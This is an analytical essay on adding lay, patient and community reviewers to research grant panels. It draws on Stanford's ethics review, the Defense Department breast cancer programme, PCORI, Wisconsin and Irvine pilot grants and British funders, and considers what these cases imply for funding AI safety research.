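In 2024 the team urged the National Science Foundation to adopt something similar. The foundation's applicants already have to describe how their work might benefit society, and the team wanted them to describe possible harms as well. The team recommended adding one or two people to existing panels, which it thought might take less time than a separate review.

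Magnus considered scale the biggest challenge, since reviewing 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 4,000. The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme had a similar process on a larger scale, as *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes. Applicants completed an ethics checklist, and two or more independent experts screened proposals in line for funding. In one part of the programme, staff first checked which proposals with no obvious ethical issue needed a full screening.

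Scale should be less of a problem for AI safety, since a review like Stanford's would have needed to cover only the Alignment Project's 60 winners.

### Who sits on the panel

The first panel included specialists in anthropology, communication, computer science, history, management, medicine, philosophy, political science and sociology. For 2021–22, Stanford listed seven professors and two staff members who worked on ethics. The panelists came from a much wider range of disciplines than the Alignment Project's advisory board, but they all worked for Stanford.

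None of these accounts mentions a community member on the panel, or a decision for or against having one. Levi's plans in 2021 focused on supporting the professors without taking too much of their time. When the team advised the National Science Foundation on extra reviewers, it again recommended specialists, this time with expertise in both social structures and the project's subject.

The omission is a little surprising because the founders modelled the scheme on institutional review boards, which under federal rules must each include someone from outside the institution and someone whose main concerns are not scientific. The Stanford panel has also identified the exclusion of affected communities as a risk in about a quarter of HAI projects, and the same criticism applies to the panel.

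The review addresses this by encouraging researchers to involve affected people in their projects. That may be more useful than a seat on the panel, since a patient who works with a team for a year can influence many more decisions than one who comments on a single page. But the researchers choose whom to involve, usually after settling the main idea, and the people they choose have no say over funding.

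Panellists also have to question colleagues. Only Stanford faculty can lead an application, so a professor on the panel may be reviewing someone from the same department or a future collaborator. Science Foundation Ireland used academics from abroad to avoid such conflicts. An outside lay member would risk less by being blunt, but would need some confidence to tell a professor that a project could hurt people.

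### What experts can and cannot supply

Experts know about problems that have arisen elsewhere. Magnus recalls a team developing wearable robotic devices that had thought carefully about the safety of its research participants. It had not considered the privacy problems likely to arise once people wore the devices outside the laboratory, though such problems had already been researched. Another team wanted to build an AI tool for diagnosing certain cancers. The researchers and the panel considered whether insurers might use it to refuse claims, and panellists worried that it could reproduce existing racial and economic disparities in treatment.

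Experts can also tell when a promise is too vague. In an example from Stanford HAI, panellists might find it insufficient for a team to say only that its tool will support doctors' decisions without replacing them. They could ask what in the design would stop a doctor from just accepting the tool's answer, and what would happen to patients with complicated illnesses. A lay member might well have the same worry, but someone who has read dozens of these statements will find it easier to say what is missing.

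The strongest case for experts comes from a project to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The researchers realised from the examples on the form that someone could use their algorithm to develop poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought a tool so attractive to malicious users needed stronger safeguards. The researchers then consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the review team for help. That team then developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

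This is the Stanford case closest to catastrophic risk, and a lay member would have struggled to contribute much. Judging the danger required knowledge of chemistry and of how easily someone could adapt the algorithm. It is also the best-documented example of the review changing what scientists did, since the scientists sought further advice that nobody required.

Experts are weaker on the details of a harm. The panel could foresee that an insurer might misuse the cancer tool. A patient who had appealed against an insurer's refusal to pay would know which documents the insurer demanded and how long treatment was delayed. The researchers might learn from this what the tool should record so that a patient could challenge its result. A sociologist who had interviewed such patients could supply some of these details, but the panel would have to include one.

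Experts also cannot settle how much risk other people should accept. A more sensitive cancer test finds more tumours early but also frightens more healthy people with false alarms. Statisticians can estimate both numbers, but how sensitive the test should be depends on what patients care about, and patients have not authorised a professor to guess on their behalf.

Stanford could test how much its experts miss by showing old statements, without the panel's comments, to people each project might affect. For comparison, a second group of academics would read the same statements. If the affected people raised serious risks that neither the panel nor the second group had seen, the case for adding them to the panel would be much stronger.

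### How academics and non-academics judge impact

In the Irish study of science and engineering grants, Luo and colleagues found that panels that included people from industry and government explained impact differently from panels of academics alone. The mixed panels put more weight on the applicants' record and resources, and on training, collaboration and public outreach, than on scientific achievements such as publications.

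That difference would matter in AI safety. Suppose two teams propose equally good methods for detecting when a model is hiding something, and one has already arranged for a developer to try its method. A reviewer who expects impact to follow from good papers would score them about the same, while one who looks at collaboration would prefer the team with the developer.

Some academics welcomed reviewers from industry. Luo quotes one who wrote about new treatments in proposals but admitted having no real idea how to get from the laboratory to the patient, and who valued industrial reviewers because they had done it all their working lives. Others thought academics were better judges of their colleagues' likely impact, or feared that industry's agenda would threaten basic research. That fear has some force for AI, where reviewers from industry might work for the companies whose products the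 research examines. Reviewers who know how to bring a product to market also may not know whom it might hurt.

It is hard to tell from the Irish reports whether the academics changed their minds. Each reviewer wrote a report after the panel discussion, so an academic's comment on local jobs might repeat what someone from industry had said there. Comparing only the academics' reports from panels with and without outsiders would help a little.

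In Britain's 2014 national assessment of university research, more than 250 non-academics made up 23 per cent of the members of the panels judging impact. According to Luo, academic and non-academic reviewers varied widely in what they considered excellent impact and good evidence of it. A funder that averaged such scores would be combining judgments based on different standards. Luo recommends first deciding what kind of impact a programme should have and for whom, and thinks non-academics are most useful when the aim is narrow. On that advice, a call for research on wrongful welfare decisions would suit a mixed panel better than a general fund for alignment would.

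UKRI counts non-academic reviewers among the changes to peer review that have plenty of evidence. Much less of it concerns how scientists think afterwards. CoARA's *Including non-academics in evaluation* (2026) lists four works, two of which are the Irish study and Luo's own summary of it.

Stanford is unusually well placed to add to this evidence because some researchers apply more than once and write a new statement each time before the panel responds. If returning applicants identified more risks on their own than first-time applicants in the same year, they probably learned from the review. Statements from the early years would be most useful, since researchers can now have an AI model write theirs.

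## Patients voting beside scientists in American medical research

Two American funders of medical research have let patients vote on the same panels as scientists and have analysed the scores. The Defense Department's Breast Cancer Research Program has seated patients since 1995, and the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) since 2012. In both, patients and scientists discuss proposals together, whereas some other schemes have a community committee review proposals after the scientists have finished. Neither funder supports AI safety research, so their results may not carry over.

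### How survivors got onto the panels

The National Breast Cancer Coalition formed in 1991, inspired by AIDS activists. Fran Visco, a Philadelphia lawyer and breast cancer survivor, joined its first board and later became its president. She told the Cancer History Project, an online archive, how the board decided what to ask of Congress. Members suggested amounts from $1 million to $2 billion, until one said she wanted to know what the scientists needed. The coalition held its own hearing, where researchers described promising work that lacked money, and decided to ask for an extra $300 million. The National Cancer Institute was then spending about $100 million on breast cancer.

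Part of the money went to the Army because of a Senate voting rule. An attempt to move funds from the defence budget to the domestic one needed a supermajority and failed. According to The Cancer Letter's *How 1960s activism shaped the movement*, leaving $210 million in the defence budget for breast cancer research needed only a simple majority, and that passed.

The coalition came to prefer this arrangement. When Visco asked the head of the National Cancer Institute what he would do differently with his share, he compared the institute to a battleship that could not turn quickly. A general at Fort Detrick in Maryland offered her group "a seat at the table". Visco thinks the Army felt it had something to prove to women after the Tailhook scandal, in which military aviators had assaulted women at a convention.

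Survivors gained their seats in two stages. The Army first asked the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, how to run the programme. According to the Institute's *A Review of the Department of Defense's Program for Breast Cancer Research* (1997), it recommended that panels of scientists judge merit and that a separate council, including survivors, choose among the good proposals according to the programme's aims. The council first met in 1993, and the coalition's members used their influence there to press for survivors on the scientific panels too. Visco says this was not easy, but in 1995 they succeeded, and survivors gained a vote on the science of individual proposals.

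The coalition also prepared advocates for the job through Project LEAD, a course in basic science and epidemiology that scientists helped to design. Visco explained that members wanted to make a real difference and not just add a line to their CVs.

### The 1995 round

The Defense Department calls these panel members consumer reviewers. In 1995 all of them were women who had survived breast cancer, and each had to be nominated by an organisation. Each panel had 15 to 20 members, including two consumer reviewers. Each scientist led the review of about ten proposals. Each consumer reviewer commented on about fifteen, which the organisers assigned at random, but never led a review. After discussing a proposal, every panel member scored it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

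*Quantitative impact of including consumers in the scientific review* (Andejeski, Bisceglio and colleagues, 2002) recalculated the results of 42 panels without the consumer reviewers' votes. The panels' 85 consumer reviewers and 638 scientists scored 2,190 proposals in total.

| Effect of the consumer reviewers' votes | Share of proposals | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| No change in the final score | 76.2% | 1,669 |
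| Better score | 15.2% | 333 |
| Worse score | 8.6% | 188 |

The score changed by no more than 0.1 in all but 13 cases. Consumer reviewers gave slightly more favorable scores than scientists, but overall the two groups voted alike.

This is useful evidence on whether lay members can cope with technical work. Laboratory research made up 82 per cent of what the programme funded in 1998, according to *Consumer Inclusion in Breast Cancer Scientific Peer Review Panels*, by CDMRP, the office that runs the Defense Department's medical grants. Survivors without scientific training voted on cell biology, and their votes did not much change the ranking. But they may have agreed with the scientists either because they could judge the work themselves or because they had just heard fifteen scientists discuss it.

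The study is not independent. Visco is one of its authors, and so are Irene Rich, who directed CDMRP until 1998, and Andejeski, who ran its consumer programme (Rich, Andejeski and colleagues, 1998). They had reason to want the experiment to look good, though it isn't obvious which result would have suited them. A large change in scores would have alarmed the scientists, and no change would have made the votes look pointless.

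Panel members also filled in questionnaires before and after the meetings. Their opinions of consumer reviewers were generally favourable beforehand and more so afterwards. Among scientists, 83.9 per cent thought it beneficial to have consumer reviewers on the panels and 74.7 per cent saw no drawbacks. Among consumer reviewers, the figures were 98.2 and 87.3 per cent.

Support rose during the 1995, 1996 and 1997 rounds, but the surveys can't show how much of the rise came from working with survivors. Every panel had consumer reviewers, so there was no comparison group. CDMRP could match before-and-after questionnaires for only 61 per cent of participants in 1995 and about two-thirds in the later years, and people who disliked the experience may have skipped the second form. Some members also served more than once, and CDMRP warns that people may have answered differently because they knew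 it was studying them.

The questionnaires also asked which features of an application had influenced members, including its scientific merit and the concerns of people at risk. CDMRP found that the main features influenced similar proportions of consumer reviewers and scientists. It does not conclude that scientists gave the concerns of people at risk more weight after serving with survivors, the change a funder interested in social impact would most want to see.

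### Two votes in seventeen

The small changes in 1995 follow partly from the seating plan. The effect of lay votes on an average score depends on the lay members' share of the votes and on how far their average is from the scientists':

change in score = lay share of votes × gap between the two averages

A typical panel had 15 scientists and two survivors serving as consumer reviewers. If the scientists' scores averaged 2.0 and both survivors gave 1.5, the panel's average would be 1.94. To move the average by 0.2, the survivors would have to differ from the scientists by 1.7 points, for example by giving 1.3 to a proposal that the scientists rated 3.0. Even if every scientist gave the worst possible score and both survivors gave the best, the average would move by less than half a point.

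A disagreement of half a point is more realistic. To move the average score by 0.2, lay members would then need 40 per cent of the votes, or ten seats on a panel with 15 scientists. This arithmetic doesn't depend on the lay members being patients, so it also applies to any AI safety panel that averages its scores.

Rounding hides some of the disagreement. The changes come in steps of 0.1, so the programme evidently reported scores to one decimal place. If the exact averages were spread evenly between the steps, an average shift of 0.024 would have been enough to change 24 per cent of the rounded scores. Survivors cast two of the seventeen votes, so a shift of that size implies that they and the scientists differed by roughly 0.2 points on a typical proposal.

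If members' scores for the same proposal typically varied by about a third of a point, removing two scientists at random would also have changed about a quarter of the results. Andejeski and colleagues' figures are therefore compatible with survivors having voted like two more scientists who scored slightly generously.

### When a tenth of a point matters

A change of 0.1 matters only to a proposal near a cut-off, but the programme had several cut-offs. In 1995 the top quarter of proposals won a funding recommendation without further review. The second panel read summaries of the other proposals that scored 2.9 or better. It received only the titles of the rest, though it could ask for more.

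In 1996 the automatic awards ended, and a score of 1.9 or better guaranteed a full discussion at the second stage. In the example above, the survivors' votes would have won the proposal that discussion by moving the scientists' 2.0 to 1.94, which rounds to 1.9. A proposal that scored slightly worse than 1.9 went to a single reviewer, who could call it up for discussion on certain grounds, including a minority opinion on the first panel, so a survivor who lost the vote could still help a proposal by making her disagreement clear.

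The number of proposals that crossed a cut-off because of survivors' votes depends on how many had scores close to it. If the 2,190 proposals had been spread evenly between 1.0 and 5.0, about 53 would have had each possible score. Survivors' votes would have lifted about eight proposals over any one cut-off and pushed about five below it. Research grants were usually capped at $800,000, so where the cut-off decided funding, a handful of changes could redirect several million dollars.

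### Influence that a recalculation misses

Andejeski and colleagues recalculated the scores without the survivors' votes, but this could not show whether the survivors' comments had changed the scientists' votes. Suppose 15 scientists think a trial deserves a 2.0 until a survivor points out that few women would agree to a biopsy every week in the middle of chemotherapy. Her remark persuades everyone, and all 17 members give the trial a 2.5. Without the two survivors' votes the score is still 2.5, so the recalculation shows no effect, even though her remark worsened the score by half a point.

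Survivors can also give way to the scientists. Survivors who would have given 1.5 on their own may settle for 2.0 after hearing the scientists' objections, and the recalculation again shows no effect. Scores from before the discussion, which PCORI later collected, would help to tell these cases apart.

The study also covers only the first of the programme's two panels. The second had survivors on it from the start and advised on how to divide the whole budget. In 1996 it changed the programme's stated mission to eradicating breast cancer, put $40 million into grants for untested ideas and cut the research description for those grants to as little as five pages. Its members disagreed about the emphasis on untested ideas, and the Institute of Medicine does not say which side the survivors took. But a vote on what kinds of research to invite can affect hundreds of proposals at once, so survivors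 may well have had more influence on the second panel than through their scores on the first.

### PCORI's first round

Congress authorised PCORI in 2010, as part of the Affordable Care Act. Its first full round of review, in 2012, gave non-scientists a much larger share of the votes. Shepherd, Frampton and colleagues (2018), in *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, describe the steps:

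1. Three scientists scored each of the 480 proposals online, without discussion.
2. The best third, 152 proposals, went to two new scientists, one patient and one "stakeholder", such as a nurse, doctor or caregiver. These four could see the first scientists' scores and comments.
3. The best 98 of those went to a meeting, where the 21 members of a panel discussed each one and gave a final score.
4. The 25 proposals with the best final averages won funding.

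*Engaging patients and stakeholders in research proposal review* (Fleurence, Forsythe and colleagues, 2014) reports that only 13 of those 25 winners had been in the top 25 after the scientists' first review. Twelve of the winners would have been different if PCORI had funded the top 25 from that review.

It is tempting to credit the patients with all twelve, but they were only one of several things that changed. None of the scientists who took the lead in the second phase had read the same proposals in the first. The first phase relied on three people's scores, the last on twenty-one. The final panel met and talked. The criteria changed as well: patients and stakeholders based their scores on three of PCORI's eight criteria, and PCORI itself wrote that the second phase as a whole relied mainly on three. (The accounts differ slightly on which three, but both include patient-centredness and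 the potential for improvement.)

New scientists could have changed a good part of the list even without patients. Shepherd and colleagues also review a Canadian test by Mayo and colleagues, in which 11 experienced researchers ranked 32 proposals and ten won funding. Mayo and colleagues calculated that if only two members had read each proposal, every winner would have missed the cut with some pairs of reviewers, from 9 per cent of pairs for the most secure winner to more than half for the least secure. They estimated that stable decisions needed at least ten reviewers. PCORI's first phase used only three, so its top 25 was probably unstable before any patient saw it.

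Still, the two lists overlapped more than chance would produce. Thirteen of the scientists' original favourites survived. If the panels had picked 25 of the 98 at random, about six would have, assuming all the favourites were among the 98.

Patients were also a minority of the non-scientists. The second phase involved 59 scientists, 21 patients and 31 stakeholders, so patients held just under a fifth of the votes and non-scientists together held almost half. A half-point disagreement between scientists and everyone else would move the average score by nearly a quarter of a point, four times as much as on a 1995 Defense Department panel. But some of that shift would come from doctors and nurses, who know the illness from treating it.

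PCORI could have narrowed down the cause by recalculating the second-phase ranking twice, once without the patients and once without an equal number of scientists. But scientists rejected 328 proposals before any patient had a say, and no result from this round could show which of these the patients would have kept.

### Who moved towards whom

Before the meetings in that first round, there was little agreement between the lead scientists and the lead patients and stakeholders. Fleurence and colleagues found that afterwards the lead reviewers' scores were somewhat closer and the full panel agreed much more strongly. Frank, Forsythe and colleagues (2015) reported in *Conceptual and practical foundations of patient engagement in research* that patients and stakeholders changed their scores more than scientists did.

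In a 2013 round, scores ran from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). PCORI (2013) reported that about half of the scores in every group changed by more than one point during the discussion. Changes of more than two points varied more between groups, occurring in 16 per cent of scientists' scores, 26 per cent of patients' and 31 per cent of stakeholders'.

Discussion should produce some of this change. A patient who learns that a study is too small to detect any benefit ought to lower her score. But if she drops a sound objection because a professor disagrees, the panel loses the perspective it invited her to provide, and the scores don't show which of these happened. Patients' first scores may also have been more extreme, which would leave them more room to move.

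Discussion can give lay members less influence than they would have by voting without a meeting. Suppose half of a panel are scientists who initially score a proposal 3, and the other half are patients and stakeholders who score it 6. Without a meeting, the average is 4.5. If discussion moves everyone to 3.5, the panel agrees perfectly, but at a score much closer to where the scientists began. A funder that reports only growing agreement can't tell whether this has happened. It needs to publish both groups' scores from before and after the discussion.

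Patients and stakeholders seemed to score more harshly than scientists in the first round, but this did not last. In *Scientist, Patient, and Stakeholder Roles in Research Application Review*, Forsythe, Frank and colleagues analysed 1,312 applications from five rounds between 2013 and 2015. Before discussion, scientists gave worse scores, averaging 4.9 against 4.2 from both patients and stakeholders. One likely reason is that patients no longer saw only proposals that scientists had already filtered. Weak methods would lower a scientist's score more than a patient's, because patients did not have to score technical merit. Together with the slightly generous scores from survivors in 1995, these results give no sign that patients are by nature tougher or softer judges than scientists.

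In those five rounds, scientists' early marks for technical merit predicted the final scores of every group, including patients, better than any other mark did. One patient explained that money is poorly spent on a study that nobody can carry out. All three groups' marks for a proposal's potential to improve care were also associated with a better chance of funding, according to *Unique Review Criteria and Patient and Stakeholder Reviewers* (2018), the published version of the analysis. For patient-centredness, the scientists' marks were the ones associated with funding, which is a little odd because patients should be the authority on that criterion. PCORI's own staff did the analysis, and these correlations don't prove that a patient's mark changed a decision, since good proposals tend to please everyone.

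### Whose opinion counted

Some reviewers in PCORI's first round described a hierarchy on the panels, and scientists worried about the technical knowledge of some of the other reviewers. In interviews after a 2013 round, one reviewer thought patients had censored themselves because "they just felt like they didn't have a right to their opinion". In the survey for that round, 94 per cent of scientists agreed that scientists had been receptive to what patients and stakeholders said, and none strongly disagreed, whereas 14 per cent of patients strongly disagreed. That was probably only a handful of patients, but the scientists' view of their own openness is weak evidence of how receptive they were.

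Later surveys were more reassuring. Forsythe, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Researchers, Patients, and Stakeholders Evaluating Comparative-Effectiveness Research*, collected 925 survey responses from five rounds. More than 80 per cent of every group said other reviewers had influenced their final scores. Fewer than ten patients and stakeholders complained in their comments that scientists dominated the discussion. About twenty reviewers mentioned a lack of technical expertise among patients and stakeholders, and a third of these reviewers were patients or stakeholders themselves.

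The surveys were anonymous, which should have encouraged frankness, but complaints about domination appeared only if someone chose to write them down. A patient who felt she had no right to an opinion in the meeting might not volunteer one in a survey afterwards.

Reviewers valued patients most for their practical knowledge. Patients could say whether a study expected too much of its participants and whether the results it planned to measure mattered to people with the illness. One scientist wrote that, on particular proposals, a different view from a patient or stakeholder had "caused me to reconsider" the study's strengths or weaknesses.

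Between May 2014 and February 2015, the share of scientists who strongly agreed that the potential to improve care was very important to their scores rose from 62 to 77 per cent, which hints at a broader change. Working with patients could explain the rise, but so could better training or, because the survey did not follow individuals, a different set of scientists.

### How both programmes involve patients now

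The Breast Cancer Research Program has increased the survivors' share of the votes. In 2014, advocates made up 127 of its 541 scientific reviewers, or 23 per cent, up from 12 per cent in 1995, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs Review Process* (2016). If advocates' scores differed from the scientists' by half a point, the average would move by about 0.12, twice as far as in 1995. Advocates also held five of the 16 seats on the second panel.

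In 2014, other Defense Department programmes, for research on Alzheimer's disease and on substance abuse, had no advocates on their second panels. The department now says in CDMRP's *Consumer Involvement Frequently Asked Questions* that consumer reviewers sit on every panel with a full vote. They may be patients, survivors, relatives or caregivers, and a scientific panel usually has one to four of them.

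Most candidates for consumer reviewer need a nomination from an advocacy organisation, a CV, and an essay about their advocacy and their efforts to learn the science, followed by a telephone interview. Those selected spend about 40 hours preparing over four to six weeks. An experienced consumer reviewer mentors them, and a staff scientist explains the proposals. They may receive a small fee. CDMRP generally keeps consumer reviewers who have scientific training off panels in their own field, so that they serve as lay members rather than additional experts. All consumer reviewers must comment on a proposal's likely impact.

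The programme also brings advocates into the research itself. Teams must include at least two consumer advocates for most of its larger 2026 awards, which provide up to $21 million per project, according to CDMRP's *Breast Cancer Research Program Anticipated Funding Opportunities for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The smaller awards for early ideas do not require this. Congress gave the programme $145 million for the year (CDMRP, 2026), less than the $210 million it started with, even before adjusting for inflation. The National Breast Cancer Coalition has lobbied for the money every year since 1992.

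At PCORI, two scientists, one patient and one stakeholder read each proposal, and the panels have roughly the same proportions. The institute gives new patient reviewers a mentor. PCORI's *Making Research More Patient Centered, One Application at a Time* (2019) reports that the institute expanded its training and added a criterion on the team's qualifications.

The biggest change since the first round is that scientists no longer discard two-thirds of the proposals before patients see them. PCORI replaced the two phases with one, as Recio-Saucedo and colleagues note. In the rounds that Forsythe and colleagues studied, about half of the proposals went forward to a meeting, based on the average of all four readers' first scores. A patient's score could therefore send a proposal to the meeting that two scientists would have dropped.

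## Community committees and lone lay members in health research

At the Defense Department and PCORI, patients vote in the same meetings as scientists. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, scientists decide which proposals are sound, and a separate committee of people from outside the university then re-ranks the sound ones. Some British health funders have instead added one or two lay members to a committee of academics, though two of those funders later stopped doing so. All of these cases concern health research. The studies most similar to technical AI safety research are early laboratory studies, which are also several steps from practical use.

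### A committee that reorders the scientists' list

The University of Wisconsin's Institute for Clinical and Translational Research (UW ICTR) awards grants for pilot studies, small projects that give researchers first results to show a larger funder. Community representatives trained in peer review read the proposals that experts have already approved and judge how relevant each is to communities' needs. They don't have to follow the experts' ranking, so they largely decide which approved proposals get funded.

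Projects chosen in this way have gone on to win external grants and produce peer-reviewed papers, according to Recio-Saucedo and colleagues.

The Wisconsin method allows a cleaner comparison than PCORI's first round, where several things changed at once. The scientists rank the proposals before the committee meets, so the university can count the awards that the committee changed. That count would not show that the committee chose well, because a committee that drew lots would also change awards. For example, if 20 proposals passed scientific review and there was money for 14, the committee could replace at most six of the scientists' choices, and drawing lots would replace about four.

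The later grants and papers are better evidence, because they suggest that the committee did not fill the programme with weak science. But other scientists awarded those grants and reviewed those papers, so they measure academic success. Since the committee picks projects for their relevance to communities, a fair test of its judgement is whether clinics or residents used the results. The natural comparison is with projects that both groups wanted, because the projects that the committee pushed out did not get the money to produce results.

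The community committee was still at work in 2024, when more than 70 reviewers scored a record number of proposals. A scientific committee and the community committee then reviewed the high-scoring ones, according to UW ICTR's *ICTR and WPP Fund 14 Community-engaged Pilot Projects* (2024). One of the 14 funded projects is about who looks after the babies of women in prison, and has six local organisations as partners. Another adapts a hospital's electronic reminders about a blood infection for rural hospitals. UW ICTR did not publish the rankings, so readers cannot tell whether the scientists and the community committee ranked these two projects in the same order.

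For grants starting in April 2026, applicants had to write two abstracts of up to 500 words each, one for scientists and one for lay readers. In UW ICTR's *Mentored Health Outcomes Research Pilot Award*, the institute tells them not to repeat the first in simpler words. The community abstract should "tell a story" about why the research matters and whose lives it will affect. Among the points it might cover are:

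- how many people have the problem, and what it costs
- when and how the project will help them
- how the researchers found their community partners, and whether those partners helped to shape the research question
- what evidence there is that anyone who might use the results wants the research.

The last point would be a good question to ask AI safety applicants too. A team that promises a tool for auditing welfare software could say which auditors or claimants' groups have asked for one.

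### Nearly the same marks in Irvine

Wisconsin is one of about 60 American centres that the NIH funds to turn laboratory findings into treatments and services. In a 2016 survey of 49 of these centres, 31 per cent involved community members in reviewing pilot grants. *Exploring the potential role of community engagement* (Treem, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment at the University of California, Irvine, centre.

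The centre received 53 proposals for grants of $25,000 to $30,000. After an hour of group training by phone, community reviewers scored 42 of them online, using the same criteria as the scientists. The scientists' scores alone determined which 19 proposals went forward for discussion. Treem and colleagues then recalculated the list with the community scores included.

Four of the 19 would have been different. The scientists' top 14 kept their places either way, so all four changes were among the last five places. This fits the view that lay members matter most near the cut-off. But most proposals had scores from at least four scientists, and adding one more scientist might have changed the last few places just as much.

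The two groups' scores for overall impact differed by an average of only 0.07. Their rankings were also clearly related for overall impact, strength of the research design and chance of winning further money, but not for every criterion. The community reviewers' written comments were mostly about how the project was put together and presented, rather than the science. This should reassure scientists who fear that lay people will meddle in technical questions. It also makes the agreement on research design hard to interpret, because a clearly written proposal may look well designed to someone who can't check the design.

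Most of the reviewers had advanced degrees, several were doctors or nurses, and all had some connection with the centre, which tried to match them to subjects they knew. On a five-point scale, they rated their technical knowledge of the proposals only about a third of a point lower than the scientists rated theirs. A delivery rider reviewing a machine learning proposal would probably report a larger gap.

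Still, the experiment is more relevant to AI safety than most medical examples because 40 of the 53 proposals concerned the earliest stages of research, such as finding biological signs of cancer. Many funders assume that lay people can help only when research is close to practice. The University of Michigan, which has had community partners review pilot grants since 2008, at first gave them mostly research of that kind, then added earlier research and more training, according to Piechowski, Paberzs and LaPensee in *Inclusion and integration of community and patient perspectives*. Irvine's results suggest that including lay reviewers at the early stages does little harm, but it may not add much either, since the reviewers said little about the science and agreed with the scientists' marks.

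Irvine also compared two panels directly. Seven scientists discussed one set of proposals, and a mixed group of four scientists and six community reviewers (two of them by phone) discussed another. Four proposals went to both. The panels started from the same scores and comments but often interpreted them differently. One proposal came with a lot of early data, which the scientists' panel took as a sign that the project would attract more money, while the mixed panel thought the project had outgrown a pilot grant.

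The mixed panel marked down three of the four proposals. Only scientists spoke in favour of changing those scores, so the lower scores are weak evidence that community reviewers are stricter. Two panels of scientists might have disagreed as much. None of the four proposals won a grant.

### Written critiques before the meeting

A newer American programme collects community members' opinions in writing before the scientists meet. The Forge AHEAD Center funds research on obesity, diabetes and high blood pressure in Alabama, Mississippi and Louisiana, and since 2021 it has made 33 pilot awards worth $1.7 million in total. Mugavero, Tanner and colleagues (2026), in *The Forge AHEAD Center Pilot Plus program*, set out how it chooses them:

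1. Applicants send a two-page research statement. Scientists and members of a community advisory board judge its merit and its relevance to the community, and the best applicants go on to a full proposal.
2. The applicants discuss the community's needs with board members, and write four pages for scientists and a summary for lay readers.
3. Two scientists and two board members write separate critiques. The board members use a form with questions on scope, impact and relevance.
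4. The scientific committee and the board's chair receive all the critiques, meet and set priorities.
5. An executive committee makes the final decision.

Because board members submit written critiques, the committee receives their first opinions before a professor can change their minds. Community members also see proposals at the first stage, whereas elsewhere scientists have often removed most of the proposals before community members see any. But only the chair attends the meeting. If a scientist dismisses a critique there, the member who wrote it can't respond, and the chair has to defend a view they may not share.

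Mugavero and colleagues call community relevance a "core determinant" of funding decisions. They give no example of a decision that the board members changed, and the procedure amounts mainly to commenting, the second of the five degrees of power. The centre could check whether board members influence decisions by asking the scientific committee to score each proposal before and after seeing their critiques. It should also make sure that board members don't review proposals they helped to develop. The Alignment Project had a similar problem with its research sponsors and solved it by having them withdraw before the panel met.

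### Why two British funders stopped

The best account of a lone lay member on a committee of academics is *UK research funding bodies' views towards public participation in health-related research decisions* (van Bekkum and Hilton, 2014). Van Bekkum and Hilton interviewed 30 people at ten British funders of health research in 2012 and 2013. Two of the funders had lay members on their grant committees, usually one or two at a time. Two more had tried this and stopped, and another used lay people only as outside reviewers.

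Staff at the funders that kept lay members thought they made research more relevant, helped ensure fair play and added to debates about ethics. But the staff often described lay members as having a smaller role than the experts. An academic on one committee said that lay members usually made useful contributions, which applicants might have to respond to, but that they were "never going to be a deal breaker". That is close to a definition of tokenism, though the academic may have been describing lay members' influence on whole grants and overlooking improvements to individual projects.

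The most direct explanation given for stopping was that the lay members had felt excluded, despite the funder's efforts to include them. The person who gave it had heard it from a predecessor, and it covers only one funder, but it suggests that the members themselves were unhappy with the arrangement.

Funders without lay members, including some that had once had them, raised other objections. Interviewees feared that lay people would bring emotion and personal bias to technical decisions, or would not understand the science. One academic expected a lay member to be "bored to tears and exhausted by the end of two days". Another interviewee said lay people might reject research on a disease that affects a hundred people a year, without realising that the research could explain what causes the disease.

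The two kinds of reason call for different responses. If lay members feel excluded, the funder can change how the meeting is run. The rare-disease example shows a real risk if a lay member scores the whole proposal, but the risk is much smaller if she scores only its value to patients while scientists judge what the research might reveal. The fear of boredom is mostly a reason not to invite someone to a two-day discussion without giving her a specific task.

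Van Bekkum and Hilton did not interview any lay members because so few sat on these committees, so all their evidence about how those members felt or performed comes from staff and academics. That evidence is more than a decade old, and practice has changed since, as the larger role of patients at PCORI shows. The study is still useful because funders seldom publish accounts of schemes they have abandoned.

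The Dutch panels that Abma-Schouten and colleagues observed give some reason to think that a panel's make-up matters, because arguments about benefit to society gained most where members were more diverse. But they observed only ten meetings, and the difference could also reflect the kind of research each panel was judging.

A lone lay member on a panel with fifteen academics has nobody to tell her whether an argument that confuses her also confuses everyone else. Research Impact Canada's *Power and Privilege in Peer Review*, an opinion piece, warns funders against just adding a community member to an academic panel, because researchers are used to being the experts there. The Wisconsin committee avoids much of this problem by meeting without the scientists, but its members therefore have less opportunity to change how the scientists think about social impact.

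### Remedies for deference, jargon and overwork

Lay people often defer to experts on panels because they can't assess everything in front of them. They may not want to speak first, even though that is the obvious remedy. At the Illinois Cancer Health Equity Research Center, community reviewers asked to hear the scientists' assessments before giving their own, especially for laboratory research. They wanted to concentrate on whether a project suited community priorities and could work in a clinic. The centre agreed and introduced structured forms, according to *Solution-Based Research to Address Disparities in Precision Cancer Health*.

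When the scientists speak first, lay members can understand a technical proposal more easily but find it harder to disagree with them. A funder could largely avoid this trade-off by collecting a written opinion from each lay member before the meeting, as Forge AHEAD does, and then letting the scientists open the discussion.

Jargon is easier to remedy with lay summaries, which the British funders with lay members were already requesting. Not-Equal's panel found that asking for plain language doesn't guarantee it. Wisconsin goes further by giving applicants specific questions to answer and a video on writing for community reviewers. A cheap experiment would give half of a group of lay reviewers the old kind of summary and the other half the new kind, then compare how well they can explain the project.

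Funders have also relied heavily on training. *Co-producing public involvement training with members of the public and research organisations* (Horobin, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes a course in the English East Midlands for people who comment on grant applications and patient leaflets. Twelve members of the public and five staff designed the course, and participants practised the work in small groups. Fourteen people rated their confidence, which was higher after the course, particularly among newcomers.

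Some researchers worry that training will "tame" lay members, teaching them to think like scientists and stop noticing what outsiders notice. A rise in confidence doesn't rule this out, since a tamed reviewer might also feel confident. Horobin and colleagues argue that training can make people more willing to criticise. Testing this would require giving the same proposals to trained and untrained reviewers and counting the useful objections each group raised.

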